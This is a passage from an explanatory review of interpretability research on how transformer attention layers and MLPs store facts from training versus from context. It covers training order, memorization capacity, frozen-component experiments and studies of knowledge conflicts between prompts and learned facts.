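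### Why an MLP learns simple associations first

If both attention and MLPs can store associations, the course of training may determine which one does. In *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) designed a task in which a model has to learn one thing from the context and another from training as a whole.

The model reads sequences of 256 characters, one of which is a trigger. In each sequence, one randomly chosen character is the right answer, and it follows the trigger half the time. The other half of the time, a noise token follows, which is the same in every sequence. Each sequence ends with the trigger, and the model has to predict what comes next. To predict the right character, the model has to look up what followed the trigger earlier in the same sequence, whereas it can predict the noise token just by learning that noise often follows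 the trigger.

After training, a two-layer transformer gave the noise token a probability of about 0.5, which matches the data. Removing the second layer's MLP raised the probability of the right character to about 0.98, because that MLP had been supplying the noise prediction. The second attention layer contained an induction head, which attended to earlier triggers followed by the right character and avoided those followed by noise.

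The model learned to predict the noise within the first few training steps, and the induction head developed later. To explain the order, Chen and colleagues analyzed a simpler model with one attention layer and an MLP without a nonlinearity. All trainable weights start at zero, and training takes one step of gradient descent, which changes each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Theorem 1 gives the resulting margin, the score of the noise token minus the highest score of any other token:

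$$\text{margin from the MLP} \approx \eta_f\, \alpha, \qquad \text{margin from attention} \approx \frac{\eta_v\, \alpha}{N}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of noise, $N$ is the number of ordinary characters, and $\eta_f$ and $\eta_v$ are the learning rates, which set the size of the step. With both rates at 1, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $N = 65$ (the number of characters in the two-layer experiment), the margin is 0.5 for the MLP and about 0.008 for attention. After this one step, the MLP alone would make the noise token 65% more likely than the next most likely token, while attention alone would make it less than 1% more likely.

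The MLP has this advantage because it reads only the last position, where the trigger always is. Every training example changes the same weights in a consistent direction. Attention at first weights all positions equally, so it passes on an average of the whole text, in which the trigger is only a small part. Its updates are also noisier. As $N$ grows, attention needs more examples to predict the noise reliably, while the MLP needs hardly any more.

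In the theorem, the MLP's matrix is the same size as attention's value matrix, so the MLP's advantage doesn't come from having more weights. But it depends on the learning rates, since attention could match the MLP's margin with a rate 65 times as high, given enough examples. Many models also train with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately and would probably narrow the gap. So the factor of 65 shouldn't be taken as an estimate for real language models. More generally, an MLP gets a clean signal for anything predictable from its own position.

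A second theorem shows that once the MLP predicts the noise, the next update makes attention put more weight on triggers followed by the right character than on those followed by noise. The MLP's early success thus helps separate its job of predicting noise from attention's job of finding the right character.

In a model without MLPs, attention had to do both. Its value matrix stored the association with noise in one small part, and when that part was removed, the model's predictions were mostly correct. Attention can therefore learn this kind of association too, but an MLP usually learns it sooner.

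Nichani and colleagues saw a similar order in a simplified model with only attention. The model first learned which answers each relation allows and guessed among them. For example, it named a random capital when asked for the capital of France. Later it also used the subject, in this case France. So attention, like MLPs, can learn simple associations before complex ones.

### Why weakening an MLP can bring out a fact

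Chen and colleagues then looked for the same division in Pythia-1B, a language model trained on ordinary text. They gave it the prompt "Madrid is located in" and weakened its MLPs with a method called LASER, from earlier work by Sharma and colleagues. Any matrix is a sum of pieces that each consist of one column times one row. LASER keeps the largest pieces and discards the rest. The probabilities of the top five next words changed as follows:

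| Next word | Full model | After LASER |
|---|---|---|
| the | 49.9% | 2.7% |
| Spain | 7.9% | 30.0% |
| a | 6.9% | 0.2% |
| southern | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| northern | 2.1% | 4.6% |

Removing part of the MLP weights made the fact more likely to appear, which seems to conflict with the claim that MLPs store facts. Some of the increase occurs because probabilities add up to one, so when "the" and "a" lose most of theirs, every other word gains. If nothing else had changed, "southern" would have risen to about 5.2%, "northern" to 4.7% and "Spain" to 17.8%. The first two figures are close to the real ones, but "Spain" rose to 30%, so the discarded pieces must also have somewhat favored other words over "Spain".

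The prompt doesn't contain "Spain", so the information must still have come from the weights. It could have come from MLPs that LASER left alone, from the large pieces it kept, or from attention. Sharma and colleagues found that LASER tends to help when applied to fairly late MLPs. According to Geva and colleagues, late MLPs come after the ones that add information about the subject. Weakening them could therefore remove a habit such as writing "the" after "in" without removing the association between Madrid and Spain.

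The full model also got Madrid's country right. It continued the prompt with "the north of Spain", which names the right country but the wrong part of it. When the prompt ended with "in the country of", it predicted "Spain" without LASER.

The paper's terms also make the conflict look greater than it is. Chen and colleagues call a prediction a distributional association if it depends only on the last token, and in-context reasoning if it depends on several. By this definition, recalling that Madrid is in Spain counts as reasoning because the model has to combine "Madrid" with "located in", even though the answer comes from training. Their conclusion that MLPs learn distributional associations and attention does in-context reasoning is therefore about how many tokens a prediction depends on, not where the information came from.

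They mention that the definition of a distributional association could be extended to depend on the last token's residual stream, which may contain information from earlier tokens. This reconciles the two accounts. An MLP can learn whatever is predictable from the vector at its position. Early in training, that vector mostly describes the current token, so the MLP learns that "the" often follows "in". Once attention has learned to combine several tokens, that vector can represent "Michael Jordan", and the MLP can learn facts about him.

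Pythia-1B's training is at least consistent with this. The model gave "the" a high probability after about ten steps. In a related test with sentences like "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", the model took about 2,000 steps to prefer "Mary" to both "John" and "the".

Weakening MLPs doesn't always help with tasks that need the context. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, LASER raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3 from 56.0% to 66.1% when the prompt contained one worked example. With eight examples, Phi-3's accuracy fell slightly, from 82.7% to 82.3%, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 56.0% to 53.8%. The parts of the MLPs that LASER discards evidently also do something useful.

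### Attention learns a way of reading that many memories can share

Nguyen and colleagues trained one-layer models on random bit sequences, and their experiments show in more detail how attention prepares the input for an MLP. The models had to memorize each sequence separately, but a way of reading that works well for one sequence also works well for the others.

To test what attention passes on, the researchers showed the models 1,000 new sequences and trained a simple classifier to identify each sequence from the models' activations. The classifier was right more than 80% of the time when it used the attention output, even early in training, but it never reached 50% with the MLP output, and its accuracy there declined as training went on. Attention can't have stored these sequences, because the models had not been trained on them. It had learned to produce a different vector for each sequence,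 and the MLP turned that vector into a prediction of the next bit.

Many heads read from the same few positions, whatever the sequence and however much of it the model had seen. This gives the MLP a fairly stable key for each sequence. The researchers froze the attention weights at various points in training and trained only the MLP on new sequences. The MLP learned the sequences better when the classifier could more accurately use the attention output to tell them apart.

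These results help explain the experiment that replaced all the sequences halfway through training. The models learned the second set much faster than the first, presumably because they could keep their way of reading the sequences and only had to change what they stored. For the same reason, models with the old MLP weights and the newer attention weights could still recall some old sequences.

This evidence would be stronger if Nguyen and colleagues had also reported the reverse swap, which combines the old attention weights with a new MLP. If that model also recalled some of the old sequences, attention would have to be storing part of them too.

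In language models, attention may likewise need to learn to read the context before MLPs can store facts. Nguyen and colleagues cite work by Zucchet and colleagues, who trained models on made-up facts in ordinary sentences and found that attention circuits developed before the MLPs began storing the facts.

### Memorizing text with attention frozen

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, took partly trained Pythia models, whose attention already worked, and continued training them on the usual data with some new texts inserted repeatedly. The models could still memorize the new texts word for word when the researchers froze the attention heads. So the attention heads a model learns from general text are good enough for it to store particular new texts in its other weights.

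This doesn't mean that memorization normally leaves attention unchanged. Huang and colleagues also transferred activations from a model that had memorized the texts to its control model, using models with 160 million weights. Suppose the control model receives the activations that normally go into one MLP of the other model. If its own MLP then helps to produce the memorized token, training on the text can't have changed that MLP in an essential way. They measured this with the ratio

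$$R = \frac{p_{\text{in}} - p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{out}} - p_{\text{none}}}$$

Each $p$ is how often the control model produces the memorized token. The control model receives the MLP's input from the other model for $p_{\text{in}}$, the MLP's output for $p_{\text{out}}$, and only the other activations transferred around that MLP for $p_{\text{none}}$. If $p_{\text{none}}$ were 10%, $p_{\text{in}}$ 25% and $p_{\text{out}}$ 40%, $R$ would be 50%. They calculated the same ratio for attention layers.

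Most MLPs and attention layers had a ratio above 50%, so the control model could reproduce more than half of their effect with weights that were not trained on the text. The ratio was only about 30% for the MLPs in layers 1 and 3 and for attention in layers 1 and 4. Huang and colleagues think these layers probably store some of the memorized text, which would mean that both MLPs and attention store it.

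The test is narrow because it mainly covers the next single token. Transferring the activations of one layer almost never made the control model produce four memorized tokens in a row. The control model could also predict about a quarter of the memorized tokens without any transfer because they were likely continuations, so memorizing a text doesn't require storing every word of it separately.

### What happens when one component cannot learn

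Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, froze parts of small transformers from the start, leaving those weights at their random initial values. They trained four versions:

- a standard transformer in which all weights could change;
- one with frozen MLPs;
- one with frozen query and key matrices;
- one called MixiT, in which each position always attends to earlier ones in the same random pattern, whatever the text says.

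A model with frozen query and key matrices can still partly learn where to attend, because training changes the vectors those matrices multiply, whereas MixiT can't adapt its attention to the text at all.

One test measured context memory. The model read up to 30 random pairs of keys and values, followed by one of the keys, and had to give the matching value. Another measured parametric memory. The model had to memorize 262,144 random pairs during training, with 512 possible values. Each value therefore takes $\log_2 512 = 9$ bits, for a total of about 2.36 million bits. Multiplying this total by the accuracy and dividing by the number of trainable weights gives the bits per parameter:

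| Version | Retrieval from the text | Memorized pairs | Trainable weights | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 100% | 790,400 | 2.98 |
| Frozen MLPs | 100% | 19% | 394,880 | 1.13 |
| Frozen queries and keys | 97.01% | 69% | 724,352 | 2.25 |
| MixiT | 11.24% | 67% | 724,736 | 2.18 |

(The number of weights applies only to the memorization test. The paper's text assigns the 1.13 to frozen queries and keys, but recalculating it from the accuracies confirms the values shown here.)

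Freezing the MLPs did not hurt retrieval from the text but greatly reduced memorization. MixiT retrieved the right value only 11% of the time, no better than picking one of the values in the text at random, which would succeed about 13% of the time. But it memorized almost as many pairs as the version with frozen queries and keys. Attention that adapts to the text is essential for context memory, while parametric memory depends more on trainable MLPs.

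Training can also store associations outside the MLPs. With frozen MLPs, the model still memorized about 50,000 random pairs, which it had to store in its attention weights and token vectors. Freezing the queries and keys reduced memorization from 100% to 69%, so learning them also mattered.

The comparison is also uneven, because freezing the MLPs removes 395,520 trainable weights, while freezing the queries and keys removes only 66,048. Dividing by the number of trainable weights only partly corrects for this. Another measure is the information lost per frozen weight. The model lost 1.91 million bits with the MLPs frozen, or 4.8 per frozen weight, and 0.73 million with the queries and keys frozen, or 11.1 per frozen weight. By this measure, a query or key weight contributed more than twice as much as an MLP weight.

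Trained queries and keys probably gave the MLPs better input, which let the MLPs store more, so the result doesn't mean that each query or key weight stored 11 bits. Dong and colleagues similarly conclude that MLPs matter most for memorization but that attention works together with them. Slow learning may also explain part of the losses, since all versions trained for 10,000 steps. Larger models with frozen queries and keys or fixed attention memorized all the pairs.

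### How many bits a weight can store

The standard model memorized everything in the test by Dong and colleagues, so it got the highest possible score, 2.98 bits per parameter. Its real capacity could be higher.

Nguyen and colleagues estimated that their models stored between 0.5 and 1 bit per parameter when memorizing random sequences. For every million parameters, a one-layer model memorized about 5,000 sequences of 100 bits each, and a 12-layer model about 10,000. They counted a sequence as memorized once the model predicted 90% of its bits correctly. A model that gets exactly 90% right may have stored only about 53 bits per sequence, so counting 100 bits for each could overstate the capacity. The estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out sequences the models had only partly learned, and the models were still improving slowly when training ended.

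The gap between the two estimates doesn't mean much, because their methods differ too much. Dong and colleagues used pairs that all counted equally, while Nguyen and colleagues showed some sequences far more often than others. In both studies, capacity grows with the number of weights. Nichani and colleagues give a theoretical reason why it can't grow much faster than the number of weights. To store $n$ unrelated facts with $M$ equally likely answers each, a model needs at least $n \log_2 M$ bits, and a weight with limited precision can hold only a limited number of bits.

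None of these estimates measures how much of the total is in MLPs. The 2.98 figure for Dong and colleagues' standard model is an average over all weights, including the attention matrices and the token vectors.

### Whether MLPs store more only because they are larger

In a typical layer, about two-thirds of the weights belong to the MLP. If training spread facts evenly over all weights, MLPs would hold two-thirds of them even if they were no better suited to storing them. Most of the experiments that point to MLPs can't rule this out because they compare whole layers. In the knockouts by Geva and colleagues, for example, early MLPs mattered roughly three times as much as attention for the words related to the subject, but MLPs also have about twice as many weights. Effects need not grow in proportion to size, but the gap looks smaller once size is taken into account.

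Two results don't have this problem. The theorem by Chen and colleagues shows that the MLP has an early advantage with matrices of equal size, although only for associations with the last token. In the models that Nichani and colleagues trained on facts, attention weights could replace MLP weights with hardly any loss. Together, these results suggest that MLPs learn simple associations faster than attention does, but perhaps have little or no advantage in how many facts each weight can store.

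A larger MLP also doesn't always help. Nguyen and colleagues varied the size of the MLP in their one-layer models while keeping the residual stream the same. Performance suffered when the MLP had fewer neurons than the residual stream had dimensions, but widening it further brought little improvement, probably because performance was then limited by what attention could pass on.

The evidence on where trained language models store associations is mixed. Huang and colleagues cite one study that traced memorized texts to MLPs and another that traced them to attention heads. They also cite work by Allen-Zhu and Li showing that attention heads can store facts.

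The model without MLPs that Sukhbaatar and colleagues built in 2019 suggests that where training stores associations may not depend on the type of layer. Its attention layers included persistent vectors that stayed the same for every text, so they could store associations in place of an MLP.

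## What happens when the context contradicts the weights

In the prompt about Anna, the blue tin comes from the text and Warsaw comes from training, so the two memories don't compete. They compete only when the text contradicts what the model learned, a situation researchers call a knowledge conflict. The output then shows whether the answer came from the text or from training, but not which component carried it.

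### A prompt with two possible answers

The best-known test comes from Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*. Their prompts look like this:

> The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:

Attention can find "London" by matching the question with the first sentence. The model can also get "Warsaw" from the word "Poland", if early MLPs add information about the country and attention extracts it. Both words name capitals, so a preference for the right type of answer doesn't decide between them.

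Which answer is better depends on the situation. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, point out that people usually want a model to follow the context when a fact has changed since training. Their example is the men's football World Cup, which Argentina held until Spain won the 2026 final. If someone has planted false information in the prompt, people want the model to rely on its memory instead. The test therefore measures which source a model tends to follow, and a high score for either source isn't a success in itself.

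Yu and colleagues tested Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights and GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion. The models were more likely to give a country's real capital when the country, or the false city in the prompt, appeared more often in the training text. Yu and colleagues didn't say so explicitly, but their results also suggested that larger models rely more on what they learned in training. In Pythia-1.4B, they found individual attention heads that favored one answer or the other, and weakening a head that favored the real capital made the model give the false one more often.

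### The same test on 31 models

Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the experiment with 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. They used 47,299 prompts about capitals and added five other kinds of fact. Larger models gave the memorized answer more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 over all the facts together:

| Kind of fact | Memorized answers, average | Rank correlation with model size |
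|---|---|---|
| Official language | 58% | 0.43 |
| Capital | 30% | 0.48 |
| Athlete's sport | 22% | 0.80 |
| Book's author | 18% | 0.81 |
| Company headquarters | 7% | 0.77 |
| Company founder | 7% | 0.81 |

The context can contradict a model's memory only if the model stored the fact. As a control, Fouilhé and colleagues therefore asked for the same facts without any contradicting sentence. The GPT-2 models and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights named none of the authors, so when these models repeat a false author from the prompt, they have no stored answer for it to contradict. Capitals and official languages are a fairer test, because models with at least 1.4 billion weights recalled at least 85% of them.

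The control also affects how to read the table. The two kinds of fact that most models know have the lowest correlations with size, so much of the size effect for the other four may reflect that larger models have stored more of these facts. A cleaner measure would count only the facts that each model can recall when the context doesn't contradict them. The 31 models also come from only four families, and several are versions of one another, so they provide less evidence than 31 unrelated models would.

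The effect of frequency held up in 17 of the models. Pythia-12B gave the real capital in 11% of prompts about the rarest tenth of countries and 75% of prompts about the most common tenth. The researchers estimated frequency from general word counts because not all the training texts are public. The effect disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. For Qwen3-14B this may mean little, because the model gave the memorized answer in at most 2.4% of prompts for any group of countries, too few to show a trend. But that doesn't explain why its base version, which gave the memorized answer 21% to 32% of the time, also showed no clear trend. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on far more text may store facts about even rarely mentioned countries well.

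Post-training, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant, had no consistent effect. On average, it lowered the rate of memorized answers by 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 and by 5 points in the Reasoning version of Ministral-3, but raised it by 20.9 points in the Instruct version. Some changes within these averages were larger. For book authors, the rate fell by 59.8 points in the Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights and rose by 61.6 points in the Ministral-3 Instruct model of the same size. All models received plain text without the chat formatting that assistants normally get, and could write only ten tokens, so the results may not apply to how people use them.

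### How wording changes the answer

Fouilhé and colleagues also kept the false sentence and changed the wording of the question. With the original wording, the post-trained Qwen3-14B preferred the real capital in 0% of prompts. It did so in 71% when the question was changed to the unfinished sentence "The capital of Poland is", and in 95% with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". The results for all 31 models include this 95-point change, although the paper's abstract gives 80 points as the largest effect of wording.

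A small change inside the model can produce such a large swing. The measure only records which of the two answers is more probable, so a narrow lead counts as much as a wide one. If "London" were slightly ahead in every prompt, a wording that helped "Warsaw" a little more than "London" would reverse every answer. The 95-point swing shows that the result from one prompt format is weak evidence about a model in general.

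Changes to the context also affected which answer the models gave. Stating the false capital twice made every Pythia model prefer it in 85% to 97% of prompts. A fluent passage supporting the false claim made context answers more common in all 31 models. The effect of irrelevant text varied by model. Putting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false sentence and the question raised the share of context answers from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B, but lowered it by 38.8 points in the smallest Ministral-3 base model.

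Adding "not" to the prompt was the most informative change. When the prompt began "The capital of Poland is not London", Pythia-160M still ranked "London" above "Warsaw" in 97% of cases, compared with 96% without the "not". In Pythia-12B, adding the "not" reduced the share from 51% to 9%. The small model was apparently copying a city from the prompt regardless of the "not". An answer that comes from the context therefore doesn't show that the model used the context's meaning.

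### Instructions about which source to use

Most of those models are small, and the prompts give no hint about which source to trust. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five larger assistants on factual questions about directors, authors and similar topics. Each question came with a sentence containing a false answer. When this sentence simply preceded the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models had already answered from memory earlier in the conversation, the figures fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. For the subjects with the most Wikipedia readers, they fell to about 71%.

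An explicit instruction had a much larger effect. For 100 questions, the prompt said either to use only the document or to use the model's own knowledge:

| Model | False answers when told to use the document | False answers when told to use own knowledge | Correct without a document |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 6.1% | 62.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 7.6% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 11.8% | 46.2% |
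| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 50.6% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100% | 70.8% | 39.6% |

The last column covers all 450 questions and has the same problem as the book authors. The models often didn't know the right answer, so many of the false answers didn't replace a correct one. But the comparison between the two instructions is fair, because both were tested with the same questions and false sentences. The comparison suggests that a model's preference for context or parametric memory isn't fixed. The instruction is part of the context, so here context memory helps determine whether the model uses its parametric memory.

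Differences in the documents may explain why earlier studies disagreed. Jeripity Venkata contrasts two of these studies. Models kept their learned answer about 47% of the time in Longpre and colleagues' study, but followed the document about 96% of the time in Xie and colleagues' study. Longpre and colleagues had swapped one name in an existing passage, so the rest still fitted the original name. Xie and colleagues used passages written to support the false answer throughout. This explanation is plausible and fits Fouilhé and colleagues' result with fluent passages, but Jeripity Venkata didn't test it directly.

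### Questions that need both memories

Sometimes the model has to combine the context with what it learned in training. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) gives the example "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" To answer, the model has to ignore what it learned about which country Paris is in but still use what it learned about the tower being in Paris.

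In one experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-5 answered yes-or-no questions about causes. When the prompt repeated something the model had learned in training, for example that heavy rain causes floods, accuracy was between 90% and 100%. When it added something new, for example that rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, accuracy was between 60% and 75%. When it contradicted what the model had learned, accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing. Training GPT-4o on 160 examples raised its accuracy on new information to about 90% but barely helped with contradictions.

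Some of the questions have debatable answers. In one, the prompt says that excessive rain causes deserts to expand, and the model has to say whether excessive rain helps cacti grow. A careful reader might answer no, because the premise doesn't remove the rain. Still, accuracy depended strongly on whether the premise fitted the model's knowledge, so following a false sentence is evidently easier than combining it with facts learned in training.

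### Memory heads and context heads

Several groups have looked for the parts of the model that determine which of the two answers it gives, and most have concentrated on attention heads. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) distinguished memory heads, which promote the learned answer, from context heads, which promote the one in the text. It showed that removing heads of one kind shifts the model toward the answer promoted by the other kind.

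*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu et al., 2024) examined similar heads in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B. A typical prompt was "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen et al., 2025) repeated and extended these experiments, using 10,000 prompts per model about facts the model could recall correctly without the false sentence.

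The main experiment changes how strongly a few chosen heads attend to the false word. If $a_{tj}$ is a head's attention weight from the last position to "Indonesian", the researchers replace it with

$$a'_{tj} = \alpha\, a_{tj}$$

In GPT-2, they did this to two heads that favored the true answer. With $\alpha = 1$, which changes nothing, the model gave the true answer to 412 of the 10,000 prompts. It gave 5,032 true answers with $\alpha = 5$ and 5,274 with $\alpha = 10$. At $\alpha = 100$, the intervention disrupted the model so much that it gave only 70. Changing randomly chosen heads in the same layers by moderate amounts had little effect.

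More attention to the false word leads to more true answers because these heads lower the score of the word they attend to. Suppose other heads give "Indonesian" a score of 6, and "English" gets 3 from elsewhere in the model. If one of the two heads subtracts 1 from "Indonesian", the false word still leads by 5 to 3. Multiplying the head's effect by 5 lowers "Indonesian" to 1, so "English" now has the higher score, even though the head added nothing to it.

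*Competition of Mechanisms* suggested that such heads specifically suppress false words. McDougall and colleagues studied one of the two GPT-2 heads and concluded that it suppresses copying in general. To decide between these accounts, Campregher and colleagues replaced the false word in each prompt with the true one, so that copying would give the right answer. If the heads suppressed only false words, strengthening them should not have lowered accuracy. But with $\alpha = 10$, both models gave the true answer less than 70% of the time, because the heads suppressed it just for being in the prompt.

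The GPT-2 experiment involved little recall. In 62.3% of its prompts, the subject's name contained the answer, as "Microsoft Office" contains "Microsoft". With $\alpha = 10$, the model gave the true answer to 71% of these prompts but to only 23% of the others. For 45% of the others, it gave neither the true word nor the false one. Once the heads had suppressed the false word, the model often had no strong learned answer to replace it. Pythia-6.9B depended less on such hints, and on prompts without them the intervention raised the share of true answers from about 30% to about 40%.

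### Heads that change roles

A head's role can also depend on the kind of fact. Campregher and colleagues found a head in Pythia-6.9B that favored the false word when the answer was a place and the true word when it was a language. Its average effect over all prompts was almost zero, so researchers who looked only at averages would have missed it. In GPT-2, the influential heads varied in strength but always favored the same side. Yu and colleagues had seen a related problem when the heads they found using capital cities worked poorly on other kinds of fact.

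*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) reports, according to Fouilhé and colleagues, that memory heads and context heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes only slightly. It also reports that the effect of changing several heads together isn't necessarily the sum of the effects of changing each one. A list of memory heads from one set of prompts may therefore be of little use for steering the model on another.

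### Whether a memory head stores the fact

Researchers identify "memory heads" by measuring what they add to each answer's score, or by removing them and seeing what changes. Neither test shows whether the head itself stores the fact, as the name suggests, or retrieves it from elsewhere in the model.

A head could favor "Warsaw" in at least three ways. Its own weights could map "Poland" to "Warsaw". It could extract "Warsaw" from the residual stream at "Poland", after MLPs have put it there. Or it could suppress "London", which leaves "Warsaw" as the top prediction. The two GPT-2 heads seem to suppress "London", so they don't store "Warsaw" or any other answer. Like an induction head, they carry out a general procedure, but theirs makes a token from the context less likely instead of more likely.

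Other heads may do one of the first two, since Geva and colleagues found signs of both in GPT-2 XL. None of the conflict experiments described here shows that a memory head can produce an answer that isn't already in its input. The term "memory head" is therefore best understood as a head that favors the learned answer, for whatever reason.

### Attention and MLPs on opposite sides

If attention were the memory of the context and MLPs the memory of training, the two kinds of layer should favor different answers when context and training conflict. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, found something close to this in LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Gemma3-12B, which read images as well as text. They had the models complete sentences about pictures of absurd scenes, such as "The wolf is howling at the" for a picture of a wolf howling at the sun. Without the picture, LLaVA-NeXT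 gave "moon" a probability of 78%. With the picture, "moon" fell to 17% and "sun" rose to 26%.

The researchers then converted the output of each layer's attention and MLP at the last position into scores for the two words. Attention tended to favor what the picture showed, while the MLPs tended to favor the usual answer. Both tendencies were strongest in the upper layers. Of the results from the conflict experiments, this one supports the two-memory description most directly, but it's limited in two ways.

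First, the scores show what the MLPs read out at the last position, where the text ends in "howling at the". An MLP can favor "moon" there because it often followed those words in the training text, just as the MLPs in Pythia-1B favored "the" after "in". This needn't involve any knowledge about wolves.

Second, the researchers intervened only on attention heads, choosing 20 that favored the picture and 20 that favored the usual answer. Weakening the first group's attention to the image and strengthening the second group's attention to the text raised the share of usual answers in LLaVA-NeXT to 74%, and the opposite change lowered it to 16%. So some attention heads consistently favor the learned answer, and changing attention alone can change which answer the model gives. The experiment doesn't show what would happen without the MLPs.

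### Removing MLPs during a conflict

Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, did remove MLP outputs. They also worked with models that read images, but they always gave the false information in text, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo. The question then either named the tower or showed a picture of it. They used only facts that the models recalled correctly when they weren't given false information, so the models weren't missing the knowledge being tested.

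Most models relied on memory more often when the question used a picture. The gap was largest in Gemma-3-12B, which gave the learned country of a building in 2% of cases when the text named the building and in 83% when a picture showed it. (The larger Gemma-3-27B had almost no such gap.) To find out why, the researchers measured the model's preference for the learned answer $y_p$ over the answer in the context $y_c$:

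$$M = \log P(y_p) - \log P(y_c)$$

They ran three experiments on smaller models from the Gemma, Qwen and Ministral families:

1. They removed the MLP outputs of five consecutive layers at the tokens of the name or picture in the question. For pictures, removing early or middle layers lowered $M$ considerably. For names, it had much less effect.
2. They stopped the same tokens from attending to the false statement. For names, $M$ rose sharply, so the model moved toward the learned answer. For pictures, it changed little.
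3. They blocked attention in the same way but replaced the MLP outputs at these tokens with those from the normal run. Most of the rise in $M$ for names disappeared.

The first result supports the view that MLPs supply the learned answer, and the other two show that attention affects what they supply. In the normal run, the tokens of "Eiffel Tower" in the question attend to the false statement. This changes the input to the MLPs in later layers, which then contribute less to the answer "France". Paraselli and colleagues describe this as attention suppressing recall.

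Since $M$ is a difference, the third experiment alone can't show whether the MLPs stop favoring "France" or start favoring the false answer. But if they had been strongly favoring the false answer, removing them in the first experiment should have raised $M$ for names. $M$ didn't rise much, so the researchers' interpretation is more likely.

They think pictures escape this effect because the model needs more layers to recognize what a picture shows. By the time it has linked the picture to the "Eiffel Tower" in the false statement, the MLPs have already added learned associations with the tower. To test this, they took the residual stream at the picture's tokens from an upper layer and inserted it into the first layer, so that the model began with a picture it had already processed. The share of learned answers fell to nearly the level for names.

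In this account, the context can prevent the model from retrieving the learned answer in the first place, so a conflict isn't simply decided by which memory's answer scores higher. The evidence comes mainly from the kinds of fact with the largest gaps between names and pictures, so the effect may be weaker for other facts.

### MLP neurons that affect copying

There is also some evidence that MLPs help regulate the use of the context. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) studied entropy neurons, a small group of neurons in the last MLP. The values of these neurons point in directions that the model's output matrix maps nearly to zero, so they hardly change which token ranks first. They can still make the probabilities more or less spread out, because the model normalizes the whole vector before calculating the scores.

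The prompts had the form "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". Phi-1.5 has 8,192 neurons in its last MLP. When the researchers replaced the outputs of 12 entropy neurons with their averages, the model switched to copying the context in some cases. For instance, one prompt said that Kentucky's official language was Japanese. The model had originally completed the sentence with "English", but after the change it wrote "Japanese".

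The intervention changed the source of the answer in only 1% of prompts for Phi-1.5 and 0.1% to 0.5% for the four other models. Intervening on random sets of the same number of neurons usually had an even smaller effect, but in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B, about 8% or 9% of the random sets had at least as large an effect.

Most switches to copying also didn't start from a learned answer. Phi-1.5 began to copy in 2.5% of the cases where it had previously given neither answer, but in only 0.4% of those where it had given the learned one. In Llama-3-8B these figures were 6.2% and 0.5%, and random neurons produced more switches from learned answers (0.9%). Entropy neurons may therefore reduce copying slightly, but there is little evidence that they keep the context from overriding learned facts. They are still an example of MLP weights that seem to do something other than store associations.

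### Detecting answers that depart from a document

The contrast between copying heads and MLPs also has a practical use. Many systems search for a document and place it in the prompt for the model to answer from, but the model sometimes writes something the document doesn't support. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2025) tries to detect such answers from the model's internal activity.

According to Jeripity Venkata's summary of findings by Sun and colleagues, two things tend to go wrong. Heads that copy from the context fail to retain what they attended to in the document, and MLPs add so much learned information that it overwrites what came from the document. Sun and colleagues tested both causes by intervening on the model. A detector can therefore measure, as the model writes, how much the copying heads bring in from the document and how much the MLPs change the prediction. An answer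 is suspicious if the first is low and the second is high.

Such a detector only needs the two quantities to differ, on average, between supported and unsupported answers, so it doesn't have to assume that all learned facts are in MLPs. But the results on conflicts suggest that it could mistake a contradiction for a supported answer, because the copying heads would look active whenever a model copies a word from the document, even if the answer contradicts the document. Pythia-160M gave such an answer when it said "London" after reading "not London". A large contribution from MLPs can also be harmless, since MLPs help to produce ordinary grammar and common phrases.

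The detector also does not establish whether an answer is true. If a document says that the capital of Poland is London, the correct answer, "Warsaw", departs from the document.

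## What the distinction shows about what a model knows

People often use the two-memory description to work out what a model knows. The usual reasoning relies on closed-book questions, which come without any text that contains the answer, and involves four inferences:

1. If a model answers a closed-book question correctly, its weights hold the fact.
2. If it answers wrongly, its weights don't hold the fact.
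3. If a fact is in the current text, the model can use it.
4. If someone removes a fact from the weights, the model can no longer use it.

These are sensible rules of thumb, but all of them have exceptions, and some of the exceptions are large.

### Stored, retrievable, stated and believed

"Knows" can mean several things. A fact is stored if the weights contain it in some form. It is retrievable by a certain kind of prompt if that prompt lets the model use it. The model states the fact if it writes it in its output. It believes the fact, in a modest sense, if it treats the fact as true, for instance by relying on it in other answers.

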